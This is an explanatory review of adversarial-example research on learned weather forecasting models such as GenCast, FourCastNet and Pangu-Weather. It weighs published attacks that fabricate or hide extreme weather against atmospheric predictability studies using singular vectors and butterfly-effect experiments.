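# What image-classifier robustness research does and does not teach about learned weather models

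## Adversarial examples and learned weather models

An adversarial example is an ordinary input that someone has altered slightly, using optimization, to make a neural network produce a wrong output. In the usual illustration, a classifier labels a photograph correctly, an attacker shifts every pixel by an amount too small to see, and the classifier then assigns a different label, often with high confidence. The shift is called an adversarial perturbation.

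Computer scientists have studied adversarial examples in image classifiers since 2013. Weather forecasters now use neural networks alongside physics-based models, which numerically integrate the equations of atmospheric motion. A learned weather model is a neural network trained on past states of the atmosphere to predict the next one. Early examples include GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FourCastNet from Nvidia. Like an image classifier, such a network is a differentiable function of a very large array of numbers, so the same attack methods apply to it. It is less clear whether the conclusions from image classifiers also apply, because small changes grow in the real atmosphere too.

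Four findings from vision research come up most often. Training a classifier to withstand adversarial perturbations can reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. Classifiers get part of their accuracy from non-robust features, which are input patterns that help prediction on ordinary data but that a small, chosen perturbation can make useless or misleading. A classifier can look robust because of gradient masking, in which damaging perturbations exist but the classifier's gradients do not lead an attack to them. Most published defences fail against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

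### How an attack finds its perturbation

The image x is a list of pixel values, y is its correct label and θ denotes the network's parameters. The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when the network gives the correct label little probability. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while an attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it. The change to x is limited, most commonly by allowing no pixel to change by more than a small amount ε.

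Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a false label, then used a general-purpose optimization routine to search for the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign that label, keeping pixel values within their valid range. In one demonstration, such changes made the classifier AlexNet label unrelated pictures "ostrich". More relevant here, random noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable to a person still left accuracy at 51%, while changes found by the search, about one sixteenth as large, reduced it to zero.

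A much cheaper method came a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that raises the loss, and moved every pixel by ε in that direction:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. In its best-known demonstration, an ε of 0.007, the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can store, was enough to change a large classifier's label.

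Goodfellow and colleagues explain that small changes can fool a classifier because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose one unit in a network adds up 150,000 inputs, roughly the number in a 224-by-224 colour image, each with a weight of size 0.01. If every input changes by 0.007, with the same sign as its weight, the sum shifts by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000, or 10.5. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.03. This gap between chosen and random changes widens as the number of inputs grows. It also explains why training on random noise gives so little protection. In their tests, digit classifiers trained on noisy images still had error rates of 86% and 90% on examples made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), while a network trained on FGSM examples had an error rate of 17.9%.

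FGSM takes one step and treats the network as if it were linear. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent, or PGD, the standard stronger attack. It starts from a random point inside the permitted set, takes a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, moves back to the nearest permitted point if the step has left the set, computes a new gradient there and repeats. Formally it approximates

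max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

where S is the set of permitted perturbations. Adversarial training wraps a second optimization around this one, and adjusts θ so that even the maximum is low.

Mądry and colleagues tested how reliably PGD finds the worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final loss was nearly the same every time. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated, worse perturbations that gradient-based attacks would not find.

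### How a learned weather model works

Every forecast begins with an analysis, the best estimate of the current atmosphere on a grid. The observations come from stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites, whose measurements don't line up with the grid points. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) reports that satellites supply nearly 90% of the data. Data assimilation produces the analysis by combining these observations with a short forecast from the previous analysis, weighting each by its reliability.

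For example, if the short forecast gives 10 °C with a typical error of 1 degree and a thermometer reads 13 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees, weighting each by the inverse square of its error gives the forecast four times the weight of the thermometer. The analysis is then 10.6 °C. If the thermometer was wrong, or somebody had tampered with it, only a fifth of the three-degree discrepancy reaches the analysis. The error of the short forecast is called the background error, and assimilation uses estimates of its size and its correlations between places and between variables to set the weights. The analysis, which is what the forecast model receives, is less uncertain than the short forecast because it also draws on the observations. In the example, its typical error is about 0.9 degrees if the errors of the forecast and the thermometer are independent.

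Learned models train on a long archive of such analyses. Nearly all use ERA5, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by running one fixed assimilation system over decades of observations. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) explains that ERA5 already contains a good deal of physics, because the short forecasts inside it come from the 2016 version of ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS).

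Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the common design as one equation,

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

in which x is now the global state of the atmosphere, N is the network and the step Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. Training data span about 40 years. The network receives one analysis (some designs take two successive ones), and training adjusts its parameters until its output lies close to the next. For a longer forecast, the output goes back in as the next input. This is the rollout, and a 15-day forecast in six-hour steps applies the same network 60 times. It costs very little to run. *AIFS* (2024), the paper that introduced ECMWF's own learned model, puts a forecast at minutes on a single graphics processor, against something like a thousand conventional processors for a physics-based one.

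Developers often finish training by fine-tuning a model on a centre's recent analyses, which improves its forecasts but ties it more closely to those analyses. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues saw this effect when ECMWF upgraded the IFS in 2026. GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the older version of ECMWF's AIFS, which had all been fine-tuned this way, forecast less well when given analyses from the new IFS version. The skill of Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, which had not been fine-tuned, hardly changed. These results show that skill can depend on rather fine properties of the input. They are weak evidence about attacks, because the upgrade was not designed to do harm and changed the analyses systematically, whereas an adversarial perturbation is tailored to one input.

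A deterministic model gives one forecast per analysis. Most are trained to minimize mean squared error, and when several outcomes are possible, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is their average. This makes forecasts blurry. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson describe the first generation's fields as overly smooth and lacking the small-scale features seen in observations.

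Ensemble models represent uncertainty directly by producing many forecasts from the same analysis. Google DeepMind's GenCast does this by diffusion. At each forecast step, it starts with random noise and removes it in stages, guided at every stage by the two preceding atmospheric states. Different noise yields a different, equally plausible forecast. Diffusion makes the model harder to attack because an exact gradient would have to pass back through every stage of every step, so Imgrund and colleagues had to devise an approximation for their attack on GenCast. ECMWF instead trains its ensemble model on a score that is best, on average, when the spread of the forecasts matches the true uncertainty. The US ensemble uses several saved versions of one network.

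### Which learned models forecasting centres run

As of late 2026, several centres use learned models in routine forecasting, generally alongside a physics-based system. ECMWF was the first of these centres to do so. The first version of its deterministic model, AIFS Single, became operational on 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). Version 2 of both AIFS Single and its ensemble counterpart went live with the IFS upgrade on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). The ensemble has 51 members and produces 15-day forecasts four times a day (ECMWF, *AIFS ENS v2* model card, 2026).

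The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced AIGFS, a version of GraphCast fine-tuned on NOAA and ECMWF data, in December 2025, according to its *Change Log* (2025). NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* lists AIGEFS, a 31-member ensemble also built on GraphCast, and HGEFS, which combines those 31 members with 31 physics-based ones. Germany's weather service, DWD, presented its model AICON on 2 March 2026 in *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026). Canada runs a learned model, GEML, in real time, as Ben Bouallègue and colleagues note.

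ECMWF stopped its daily runs of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet in May 2026 because the models were out of date. Researchers can still download them, and much of the evidence on robustness comes from such freely available models, so the results do not automatically apply to the systems now in service. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper produced for ECMWF, states that no real attack on an operational system has come to light.

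### Chaos, the Jacobian and singular vectors

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two states that are almost identical now will eventually lead to quite different weather. In the simplest kind of chaos, a small error grows exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on its size. If the error doubles every two days, each halving of the initial error extends the useful forecast by two days, with no limit to how far it can be extended.

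In theory, forecasts of the real atmosphere face a stricter limit. Errors at small scales, such as those of individual clouds, grow much faster than errors at the scale of a storm system, and they spread to larger scales. The smaller the initial error, the faster it grows. If the first halving of the initial error extends the forecast by two days, the second by one day, the third by half a day, and so on, the total gain can never exceed four days, however good the instruments. Hassanzadeh and colleagues use "butterfly effect" to mean this rapid growth from small scales to large ones. They report that learned models which step forward a day at a time lack it, though such models remain sensitive to their starting state.

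The Jacobian matrix J describes how small errors grow in a forecast model, whether physics-based or learned. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j when the other inputs are held fixed. A small perturbation δ to the input changes the forecast by approximately Jδ. The Jacobian of a rollout is the product of the Jacobians of its steps, so modest growth per step can compound.

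The growth of an error depends on its direction as well as its size. In a toy atmosphere described by two numbers, errors a and b in today's state become 0.9a and 1.2a + 1.5b tomorrow. An error of (0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.09, 0.27), and its length doubles from 0.14 to 0.28. An error of (0.1, −0.1) starts with the same length but becomes (0.09, −0.03), which is a third shorter. These two directions are the singular vectors of the toy model's Jacobian. The leading one, (0.1, 0.1), is the initial perturbation that grows most over the chosen time, which here is one day.

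A real model's state has tens of millions of components, which makes the contrast between random and chosen perturbations extreme. If perturbations grow tenfold along one of a million directions and keep their size along the rest, a random perturbation spread over all of them grows by about 0.005%, whereas one along the growing direction grows by 900%. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point about images with a sum over 150,000 pixels.

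A leading singular vector of a learned weather model is also an adversarial perturbation, as long as it stays small enough for the linear approximation to hold. Suppose an attacker wants to move a forecast as far as possible from the model's unperturbed forecast, measured by squared distance. For small δ, the gradient of that distance is proportional to JᵀJδ, where Jᵀ is the transpose of the Jacobian J. If the attacker starts from a random δ and repeatedly replaces it with this gradient, scaled to the permitted size, δ converges on the leading singular vector. PGD with a limit on the perturbation's total length does essentially this.

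Meteorologists and security researchers nonetheless interpret the result differently. In a good model of a chaotic system, small perturbations along a singular vector should grow strongly if they would also do so in the real atmosphere. Security researchers treat the same growth in a classifier as a defect.

### Where forecasting departs from image classification

A classifier's label is either right or wrong, and an attack succeeds if it changes the label. Weather models output fields of temperature, wind and pressure, which almost any change to the input alters slightly. Researchers therefore have to decide how to measure the change in the forecast, over which region, and how large a change counts as a failure. There is no natural common scale for comparing a two-degree error across a continent with a hurricane displaced by 200 kilometres.

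In weather prediction, the correct answer also changes when the input is perturbed. Szegedy and colleagues expected a good classifier to be robust "because small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image", and the label y in Mądry and colleagues' formula accordingly stays the same for every perturbation δ. Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the sensor's precision. Neither premise holds for a chaotic atmosphere, where a difference too small for any instrument to detect may determine next week's weather. A change in the present state would cause some change in the real future, called the true response, and a model that ignored the change would be wrong. Nobody can observe the true response directly, because the atmosphere cannot be rerun from the changed state.

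An attacker on a weather model is also constrained by physics. Wind, pressure and temperature depend on one another in the atmosphere, so a grid of individually reasonable values can describe a state that no real weather would produce. Photographs have no such constraint, because any pixel can take any brightness and the result is still a photograph. The attacker also has to get the altered values into the analysis, which checks them against other observations and a short forecast. To account for these constraints, Imgrund and colleagues require the perturbation of each variable to average zero and stay within a small standard deviation, which keeps it inside the normal uncertainty of the data. This limits the size of the changes but does not by itself make the winds consistent with the pressures.

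## The case that forecast models share the weakness of image classifiers

Several research groups have attacked learned weather models with methods from computer vision, and they conclude that these models have the same weakness as image classifiers. In their view, deliberately chosen changes to the input harm forecasts much more than random ones do, so tests with ordinary noise don't reveal the weakness. Many countries operate the satellites and stations that supply the data, and some people would gain from a false forecast. For example, a speculator might want heavy rain predicted over farmland, or a hostile state might want a hurricane to go unannounced.

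On this view, replacing a physics-based model with a neural network gives a forecasting centre a new vulnerability. Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of learned models unless the centre can fully trust its data sources.

### False and hidden extremes in GenCast

The largest reported effects come from the attack by Imgrund and colleagues on the ensemble model GenCast. GenCast starts from two analyses, each with more than five million values on the study's one-degree grid. The attack alters both analyses to raise the wind, temperature or rainfall forecast for one place two days later. The researchers drew 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban areas, gave each a random date in 2022 and attacked the three variables separately. They measured the median change over five forecasts because GenCast's forecasts vary from run to run.

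To limit the perturbation's size, they imagined an attacker controlling one polar-orbiting satellite. About 100 satellites feed ECMWF's assimilation system, so an average one accounts for roughly 1% of the observation error. They set a stricter limit, allowing noise to increase by at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. They estimated that error by comparing GenCast's one-step forecasts with the analyses for the same times.

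At this limit, the attack raised the forecast wind speed by an average of 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 °C and the rainfall by 221 mm in 12 hours. The wind figure is a 12-hour average and is close to hurricane strength. Much smaller perturbations were enough to produce a forecast of extreme weather, which the researchers defined by the largest departures from the seasonal norm in the historical record. On average, this took a noise increase of about 0.08% for wind and temperature, and less than 0.05% for rain. Sites far from the equator needed somewhat more, but less than the limit.

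The attack makes small changes across the whole globe, so these percentages are not the share of values changed. They may also understate the size of the changes. In their analysis of detection, Imgrund and colleagues add the variance of the perturbation to the variance of the background error. If the 0.25% refers to the resulting rise in the total standard deviation, the perturbation's own standard deviation is about 7% of the background error's, since √(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.07. That is about 28 times 0.25%, but still well within the ordinary uncertainty of the input.

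The same method can hide a real event. For three historical disasters, Imgrund and colleagues perturbed the analyses two and a half days before the peak, again within the 0.25% limit:

- **Cyclone Amphan (2020).** GenCast had correctly forecast heavy rain as the storm approached land around the Bay of Bengal. After the attack, the forecast rain disappeared from the target region. In the intermediate steps, the storm shed its rain over the ocean and weakened before landfall.
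- **The European heat wave of 2006.** The attack targeted only the eastern part of the heat wave, but the forecast heat vanished from neighbouring areas as well. Around the North Sea, the altered forecast fell to between 5 and 10 °C, which the researchers themselves call unnatural.
- **Hurricane Katrina (2005).** The attack lowered the forecast wind at the original landfall site near New Orleans and raised it at another location. The storm's track, which the researchers followed by its lowest surface pressure, moved to the new location, even though the attack had optimized only the wind.

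The false Amphan and Katrina forecasts each show a plausible storm, so a forecaster would find them hard to detect. This makes the attack more dangerous, but it also means that the network's output resembled real storm behaviour. The midsummer cold around the North Sea looks more like the output of a malfunctioning model. All three are single examples, so they show that such forecasts are possible, but not how often an attacker would succeed.

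### Chosen changes compared with random noise

Imgrund and colleagues found that their attack did better than two earlier attacks on diffusion models, but they did not compare it with random noise. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) compared an attack on FourCastNet with random noise in *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*

They ran the published model from ten starting dates in 2018. In one set of forecasts they moved every input value by 0.05 in the direction given by FGSM, and in another by the same amount in a random direction. The FGSM forecasts contained wind patterns that were absent from the true field, while the random-noise forecasts did not. The root-mean-square error across the model's 20 variables was also higher under FGSM than with random noise or no perturbation. In the paper's introductory example, an image classifier's accuracy stayed at 89% under random noise but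 fell to 18% under FGSM.

Zhang and colleagues' weather experiment is harsher than a realistic attack. FourCastNet works in standardized units, in which 1 is one standard deviation of the variable. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025), a study of targeted attacks, gives the standard deviation of near-surface temperature in its ERA5 data as 21 °C, so a change of 0.05 is about 1 °C at every point on the globe. Zhang and colleagues also applied the perturbation again at every step of the rollout. Someone who tampered with observations could change the first input but not the forecasts the model feeds back to itself. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the direction of a perturbation matters, but gives little evidence of how much one small change to the analysis would grow.

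Zhang and colleagues argue that the weakness is general, and they report similar results from four other sciences:

- **Aerodynamics.** A network predicted the pressure on an aircraft wing section. When they shifted the coordinates of the surface points by 3%, random shifts generally left the error below 10%, while FGSM shifts almost always pushed it above 10% and in some cases to 20%.
- **Wireless communication.** A network chose the best antenna beam for a phone. An FGSM change of about 5% to its measurements cut the data rate from 2.2 to 1.6 megabits per second, no better than a conventional method.
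- **Nuclear physics.** A network described how the pressure of very hot nuclear matter depends on temperature. FGSM caused larger errors than random changes at most temperatures, though not at all of them.
- **Chemistry.** A network predicted the energy of a methane molecule and the forces on its atoms. Its errors grew most under FGSM, even after the researchers recomputed the correct values for the shifted atoms.

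They explain these results by how networks learn. Training makes the error small at the training examples but can leave it large between them, so a small change to the input in the wrong direction may lead to a bad prediction. They regard the weakness as a natural result of training a network to be accurate, and describe failure under minimal perturbations as "completely unseen in classical methods".

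The preprint does not establish this claim, which would be a strong reason to treat learned weather models as a special risk if it were true. Zhang and colleagues did not attack a physics-based weather model. In the wireless experiment, they tested a conventional method with altered inputs, but only with random noise, not the kind of perturbation that harmed the network.

The five sciences also probably do not share a single weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the fragility of image classifiers to tiny effects that add up over many thousands of inputs. The network for nuclear matter has only one input, the temperature, so effects cannot add up across inputs, and a random change has an even chance of matching the FGSM direction. The abstract of the journal version, *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), still reports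 fragility in all five fields but adds that the patterns of failure differ between them, which suggests that the vulnerabilities are specific to each domain.

### Steering a forecast towards a chosen outcome

Attacks on image classifiers can also make the network give a particular wrong answer. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this on FourCastNet in *Forecasting Fails*. They searched for a change to the initial state that would make the model's one-day forecast resemble the weather five days after the starting time. With no limit on the change, the altered temperature forecast was closer to the day-five temperatures than to the actual temperatures after one day.

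Arif and colleagues then restricted the perturbation to make it harder to notice. Their method, WAAPO, can confine the perturbation to certain variables or to one region, and it penalizes abrupt jumps and values outside the normal range. When it altered only the near-surface temperature, the forecast still moved towards the target in much the same way. When it altered the temperature only over South America, the forecast changed only there, but the new temperatures did not match the target. They suspect that the model mixes in information from neighbouring regions, which dilutes a local change.

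These perturbations were smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. The model's developers had added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to all 20 variables, and the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the original forecast. Over the whole input, the temperature-only perturbation was 0.565 times as large as this noise, and the South American one was 0.105 times as large.

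This comparison makes the changes look smaller than they are, because the noise is spread over 20 variables and the attack is concentrated in one. A perturbation of the stated total size, placed in temperature alone, has a typical value of 0.565 × 0.3 × √20, or about 0.76 standard deviations, which is roughly 16 °C given the standard deviation of 21 °C in the *FABLE* data. A meteorologist would notice a change that large in the analysis. Arif and colleagues also don't report how much the perturbation grew, so part of the false forecast may be the altered temperature carried forward by a day. WAAPO shows that the output can be steered through one variable, but it is weak evidence that an imperceptible change would be enough.

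Deng and colleagues designed *FABLE* to change the forecast at a chosen place while leaving the rest alone. The method separates the input into broad and fine patterns in space and time, and allows larger changes to the fine ones, which preserves the general appearance of the weather map. They tested it on the CLCRN network, which they trained on daily temperature or rainfall over North America, and on a version of FourCastNet that they retrained to forecast a single variable on a coarse global grid of 2,048 points. For temperature, they aimed to shift the forecast at the chosen place by 9 to 10 °C.

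In 3,000 trials with FourCastNet's temperature forecasts, FABLE came much closer to the target than random noise did. The total error at the target, in standardized units, was 3.0 for FABLE and 37.6 for the best of several random perturbations. The random perturbations also changed the input about 20 times as much on average. Other attacks that follow the gradient over many steps reached errors as low as 0.6 but changed the input more than FABLE did. FGSM, which takes only one step, had an error of 21.3.

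| Total error at the target (standardized units) | FABLE | Best multi-step attack | FGSM | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature, FourCastNet | 3.0 | 0.6 | 21.3 | 37.6 |
| North American temperature, CLCRN | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 2.2 |
| North American rainfall, CLCRN | 69.4 | 63.0 | 70.8 | 69.0 |

The rainfall results give the view less support. At the target, random noise did as well as FABLE, and the best attack was only about 9% better. FABLE's advantage was that it left the rainfall forecast largely intact elsewhere on the map, while random noise disrupted it.

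Deng and colleagues allowed any input value to change by up to 2.5 standard deviations, or more than 50 °C for global temperature, but FABLE's average change was only about 0.2 °C. Their study adds many repeated trials, a second type of network and precise local control. But a network that forecasts one variable on a coarse grid is very different from the models that forecasting centres run, in which temperature, wind and pressure influence one another.

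### The premises behind the case

All the attacks described above use gradients computed from the model's weights, so the attacker needs access to them. Imgrund and colleagues consider this access realistic because developers have published the weights of many leading models. They acknowledge that secrecy would help the defender. An attacker without the weights could try out perturbations and watch the forecasts, but at one attempt every 12 hours, 1,000 attempts would take 500 days. The attacker might instead train a copy of the model on its published forecasts and attack the copy, but Imgrund and colleagues did not test this.

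The attacker also has to get the perturbation into the analysis. None of these studies passed falsified observations through data assimilation. The researchers changed the gridded data directly, and Imgrund and colleagues rely on their strict noise limit to represent what one satellite could achieve. The attacker would need to calculate the perturbation from a forecast of the analysis, before the analysis itself exists, and might have to keep manipulating the data as new forecasts replace old ones. FABLE requires changes to 12 successive input fields, which cover three days for FourCastNet and 12 days for CLCRN.

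Attackers have interfered with real weather data. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 intrusion at NOAA that disrupted satellite data, and a French investigation into suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Charles de Gaulle airport after unusual readings coincided with profitable bets on the weather. These incidents make a motive and some access plausible, but disrupting a data feed or a thermometer is much simpler than inserting a calculated pattern into a global analysis. The paper's main experiments instead assume access to GraphCast's finished forecast, which they alter so that separate software will report a false cyclone track. They therefore do not test whether GraphCast itself is fragile.

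A further premise is that the perturbed inputs are credible. The studies tested this only in part:

- Imgrund and colleagues found that a statistical test rarely detected their changes. They acknowledge that a check for physical inconsistencies might expose the attack, but point out that real observations contain errors and do not fit together perfectly either.
- Zhang and colleagues limited only the size of the change at each point.
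- Arif and colleagues encouraged smooth fields and normal values, but deliberately left wind and pressure unchanged when they altered the temperature.
- Deng and colleagues checked whether *FABLE* preserved the correlations between neighbouring places and times. With only one variable, they could not check whether different variables agreed.

The case also depends on the assumption that a large change in the forecast is a fault of the model. The accuracy of everyday forecasts doesn't establish this, even for changes as large as those in the GenCast study. Two-day temperature forecasts are seldom wrong by 25 °C, although every real analysis contains errors larger than that study's perturbations. But these natural errors almost never line up with the most damaging direction, so everyday accuracy doesn't show how the atmosphere would respond to the attacker's particular change.

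A direct check would be to start a physics-based model from the same perturbed state. If its forecast stayed close to the original while the network's changed completely, that would be good evidence of a fault in the network. Imgrund, Zhang, Arif and their colleagues did not run this check on their weather forecasts. The check was not possible with the *FABLE* inputs, because a physics-based model cannot start from a single variable. Imgrund and colleagues discuss physics-based forecasts as a safeguard against false alarms but reject them as insufficient, partly because a disagreement would not show which model was wrong.

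## The case that the atmosphere's own sensitivity is the right standard

Research on atmospheric predictability suggests that when an attack causes a large change in the forecast, the change is a fault only if it differs from the one that the same perturbation would cause in the real atmosphere.

Two groups of findings support this view. Small, chosen perturbations can also steer physics-based models, so the vulnerability is not specific to neural networks. When researchers add very small or random errors to the input, many learned models respond less than a physics-based model does.

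### Singular vectors in ensemble forecasting

An ensemble should cover the errors the analysis may contain. The analysis has tens of millions of values, and a centre has the computing power for perhaps 50 physics-based forecasts, so it cannot sample every possible error. Random noise would waste most of those forecasts, because much of it decays instead of growing.

In the 1990s, forecasters began to use singular vectors as perturbations instead (Winkler and Denhard, 2025, *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*). The traditional calculation needs two companion programs. The tangent-linear model computes Jδ, the linear estimate of how a perturbation δ develops, and the adjoint model multiplies the result by Jᵀ. This gives JᵀJδ, which is proportional to the gradient an attacker would follow. The Lanczos algorithm combines many such runs to find several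 leading singular vectors. Programmers have to write and maintain both companion programs for a physics-based model, whereas the software that computes gradients for training a neural network does the adjoint's work automatically.

Forecasting centres have therefore searched for the most damaging small errors in their own models for about thirty years. This practice is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' claim that conventional methods never fail under minimal perturbations. Winkler and Denhard cite a 2022 estimate that adding such perturbations, in the form of singular vectors, to the initial uncertainty shortens the predictable period by about one day.

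One day is a moderate loss next to the false extremes that Imgrund and colleagues produced in GenCast. But the two results are hard to compare because ensemble singular vectors usually maximize growth over a wide region, while the attack on GenCast targeted the weather in one city.

### Steering simulated hurricanes

Ross Hoffman, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts company Atmospheric and Environmental Research, proposed something closer to a targeted attack. He learned about chaos theory as a graduate student in 1977, according to Time, and wondered whether the sensitivity that makes weather hard to predict could also make it controllable. He published the proposal in 2002. He and his colleagues tested it on simulations of two 1992 hurricanes, Andrew and Iniki, and he described the work for general readers in Scientific American's *Controlling Hurricanes* (2004).

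Hoffman's group used variational optimization, the method by which many centres fit an initial state to observations in data assimilation. They gave it a different goal, such as a storm in another position or a weaker one. In simplified form, the computer looks for the initial change δ that minimizes

‖δ‖² + λ · ‖M(x₀ + δ) − target‖²

where x₀ is the original state, M is the physics-based forecast model and λ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with keeping the change small. Szegedy and colleagues' search for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen false label has the same structure.

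The optimized changes moved the simulated Iniki away from landfall and weakened the simulated Andrew. Discover's *Harnessing the Weather* describes them as small changes in wind and air temperature of "no more than 3 to 5 degrees". If these are degrees Fahrenheit, that is about 1.7 to 2.8 °C.

These experiments show that an optimizer can steer a storm in a physics-based model, as Imgrund and colleagues later did with Hurricane Katrina in GenCast. But they don't show that a physics-based model would respond as strongly as GenCast did to changes as small as those in the attack. The GenCast perturbations had a typical size of roughly 7% of the background error. If the background error in temperature were 1 °C, that would be 0.07 °C, or around a thirtieth of Hoffman's largest changes. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because it sets a typical value against a maximum, and it ignores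 differences in the storms, forecast periods and goals.

### Growing patterns in Pangu-Weather

A learned model's singular vectors, the input patterns it is most sensitive to, offer a clue to whether its sensitivity is realistic. The sensitivity may be realistic if these patterns sit where real storms develop, but it probably has little to do with the atmosphere if they look like noise.

Winkler and Denhard, who work at the German weather service DWD, looked for such patterns in the version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time. They used a method that needs neither an adjoint nor gradients, only ordinary forecasts:

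1. Add a small random pattern v, scaled to size h, to the analysis x₀. Run the forecast model M from both states and take the difference, M(x₀ + hv) − M(x₀).
2. Remove from this difference any part that repeats an earlier pattern, rescale the rest to the original size and use it as the next perturbation.
3. After enough rounds, summarize how the patterns turn into one another in a small matrix, compute its singular vectors and convert them back into weather maps.

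The technique is called Arnoldi singular vectors, after the algorithm used in the second step. Winkler and Denhard applied it daily from December 2024 to February 2025 to the atmosphere north of 35°N. They perturbed temperature and wind, about 13 million values, and measured each perturbation's size by its energy. Each run started from eight random patterns and took twelve rounds, which gave 96 directions.

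In the example Winkler and Denhard show, somewhat under a third of the 96 singular vectors grew over the first day. The leading ones changed the temperature mainly near the ground and the wind mainly in the jet streams, the bands of strong wind at high altitude that guide storms. When they searched the whole globe, the patterns disappeared from the tropics and concentrated in the middle latitudes of both hemispheres, although nothing in the search specified those regions. They conclude that the method finds dynamically meaningful perturbations.

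Pangu-Weather strongly reduced random noise in the first 24-hour step. The remaining noise formed larger patterns, which after two days resembled the initial singular vectors. The noise took about four days to regain its original size, while the singular vectors grew from the beginning.

These results suggest that at least part of Pangu-Weather's sensitivity follows the structure of the weather. But the researchers judged the patterns by their appearance and growth in Pangu-Weather, and did not report how the same patterns develop in a physics-based model. They also searched only 96 of about 13 million directions, so the fastest growth they found is a lower bound on the maximum. A gradient-based attack, which can use every direction, might find patterns that grow faster and look less like weather.

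### The missing butterfly effect

The evidence that learned models respond too little comes mainly from experiments with very small errors. Selz and Craig (2023) compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, DWD's physics-based model. They started both models from ECMWF's analysis for 26 June 2021, a date they chose because many thunderstorms developed over North America in the following days. They added five perturbations that represent ECMWF's estimate of the error in its analysis. One set of forecasts used the perturbations at full size, and another used them at a thousandth of that size.

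They measured how far the five forecasts spread apart by the difference kinetic energy,

DKE = var(u) + var(v)

where u and v are the eastward and northward winds roughly 9 km above the ground, and the variance is taken across the five forecasts.

At full size, the two models broadly agreed. Pangu-Weather lost some of the spread on the first day, and after three days its DKE was about half of ICON's. From the second day on, the spread grew at a similar rate in both models and in many of the same places.

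The two models responded very differently to the tiny perturbations. DKE depends on the square of the perturbation, so perturbations a thousand times smaller produce a DKE that is initially a million times smaller. In Pangu-Weather, DKE after three days was still about a million times smaller than with full-sized perturbations. In ICON, the tiny errors grew rapidly in areas of thunderstorms and rain and then spread to larger scales. After three days, ICON's DKE was about 100,000 times Pangu-Weather's, which works out at roughly a tenth of the value ICON reached with full-sized errors.

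If ICON is right, a change in today's atmosphere too small to detect would alter the upper winds three days later by about a third as much as the full error in the analysis does. The correct response to a tiny perturbation is therefore fairly large, but Pangu-Weather hardly responds. This failure would improve its score on a robustness test that rewards insensitivity to small changes.

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) repeated the experiment with six learned models: Pangu-Weather, Aurora, GraphCast, GenCast, the second version of FourCastNet, and NeuralGCM, a hybrid from Google that computes large-scale winds from physical equations and uses a network for small-scale processes. Selz and Craig also ran ICON on grids from 2.5 to 80 km to check whether a coarse grid alone would remove the effect. In the 2.5 km version, DKE rose by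 about five orders of magnitude within 12 hours. The effect was weaker in the 80 km version but still present.

Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast initial growth. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM did, but the growth was not tied to rainfall, and Selz and Craig traced it to rounding errors and similar numerical noise. When they ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on CPUs instead of GPUs, the fast growth vanished. In GraphCast, the same switch reduced the spread by a factor of about five. They could not run GenCast on CPUs.

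The models also gave different results for how far ahead weather is predictable in principle. In ICON, reducing the initial error brought less and less benefit, and the limit was 12 to 13 days by the study's measure. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no such limit.

All these experiments started from the same date and were compared with another model, not the real atmosphere. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question, but they refer readers to a different view from Vonich and Hakim, who studied optimized initial conditions for GraphCast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are more cautious and argue that a learned model is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a numerical one, since it may represent the weather differently.

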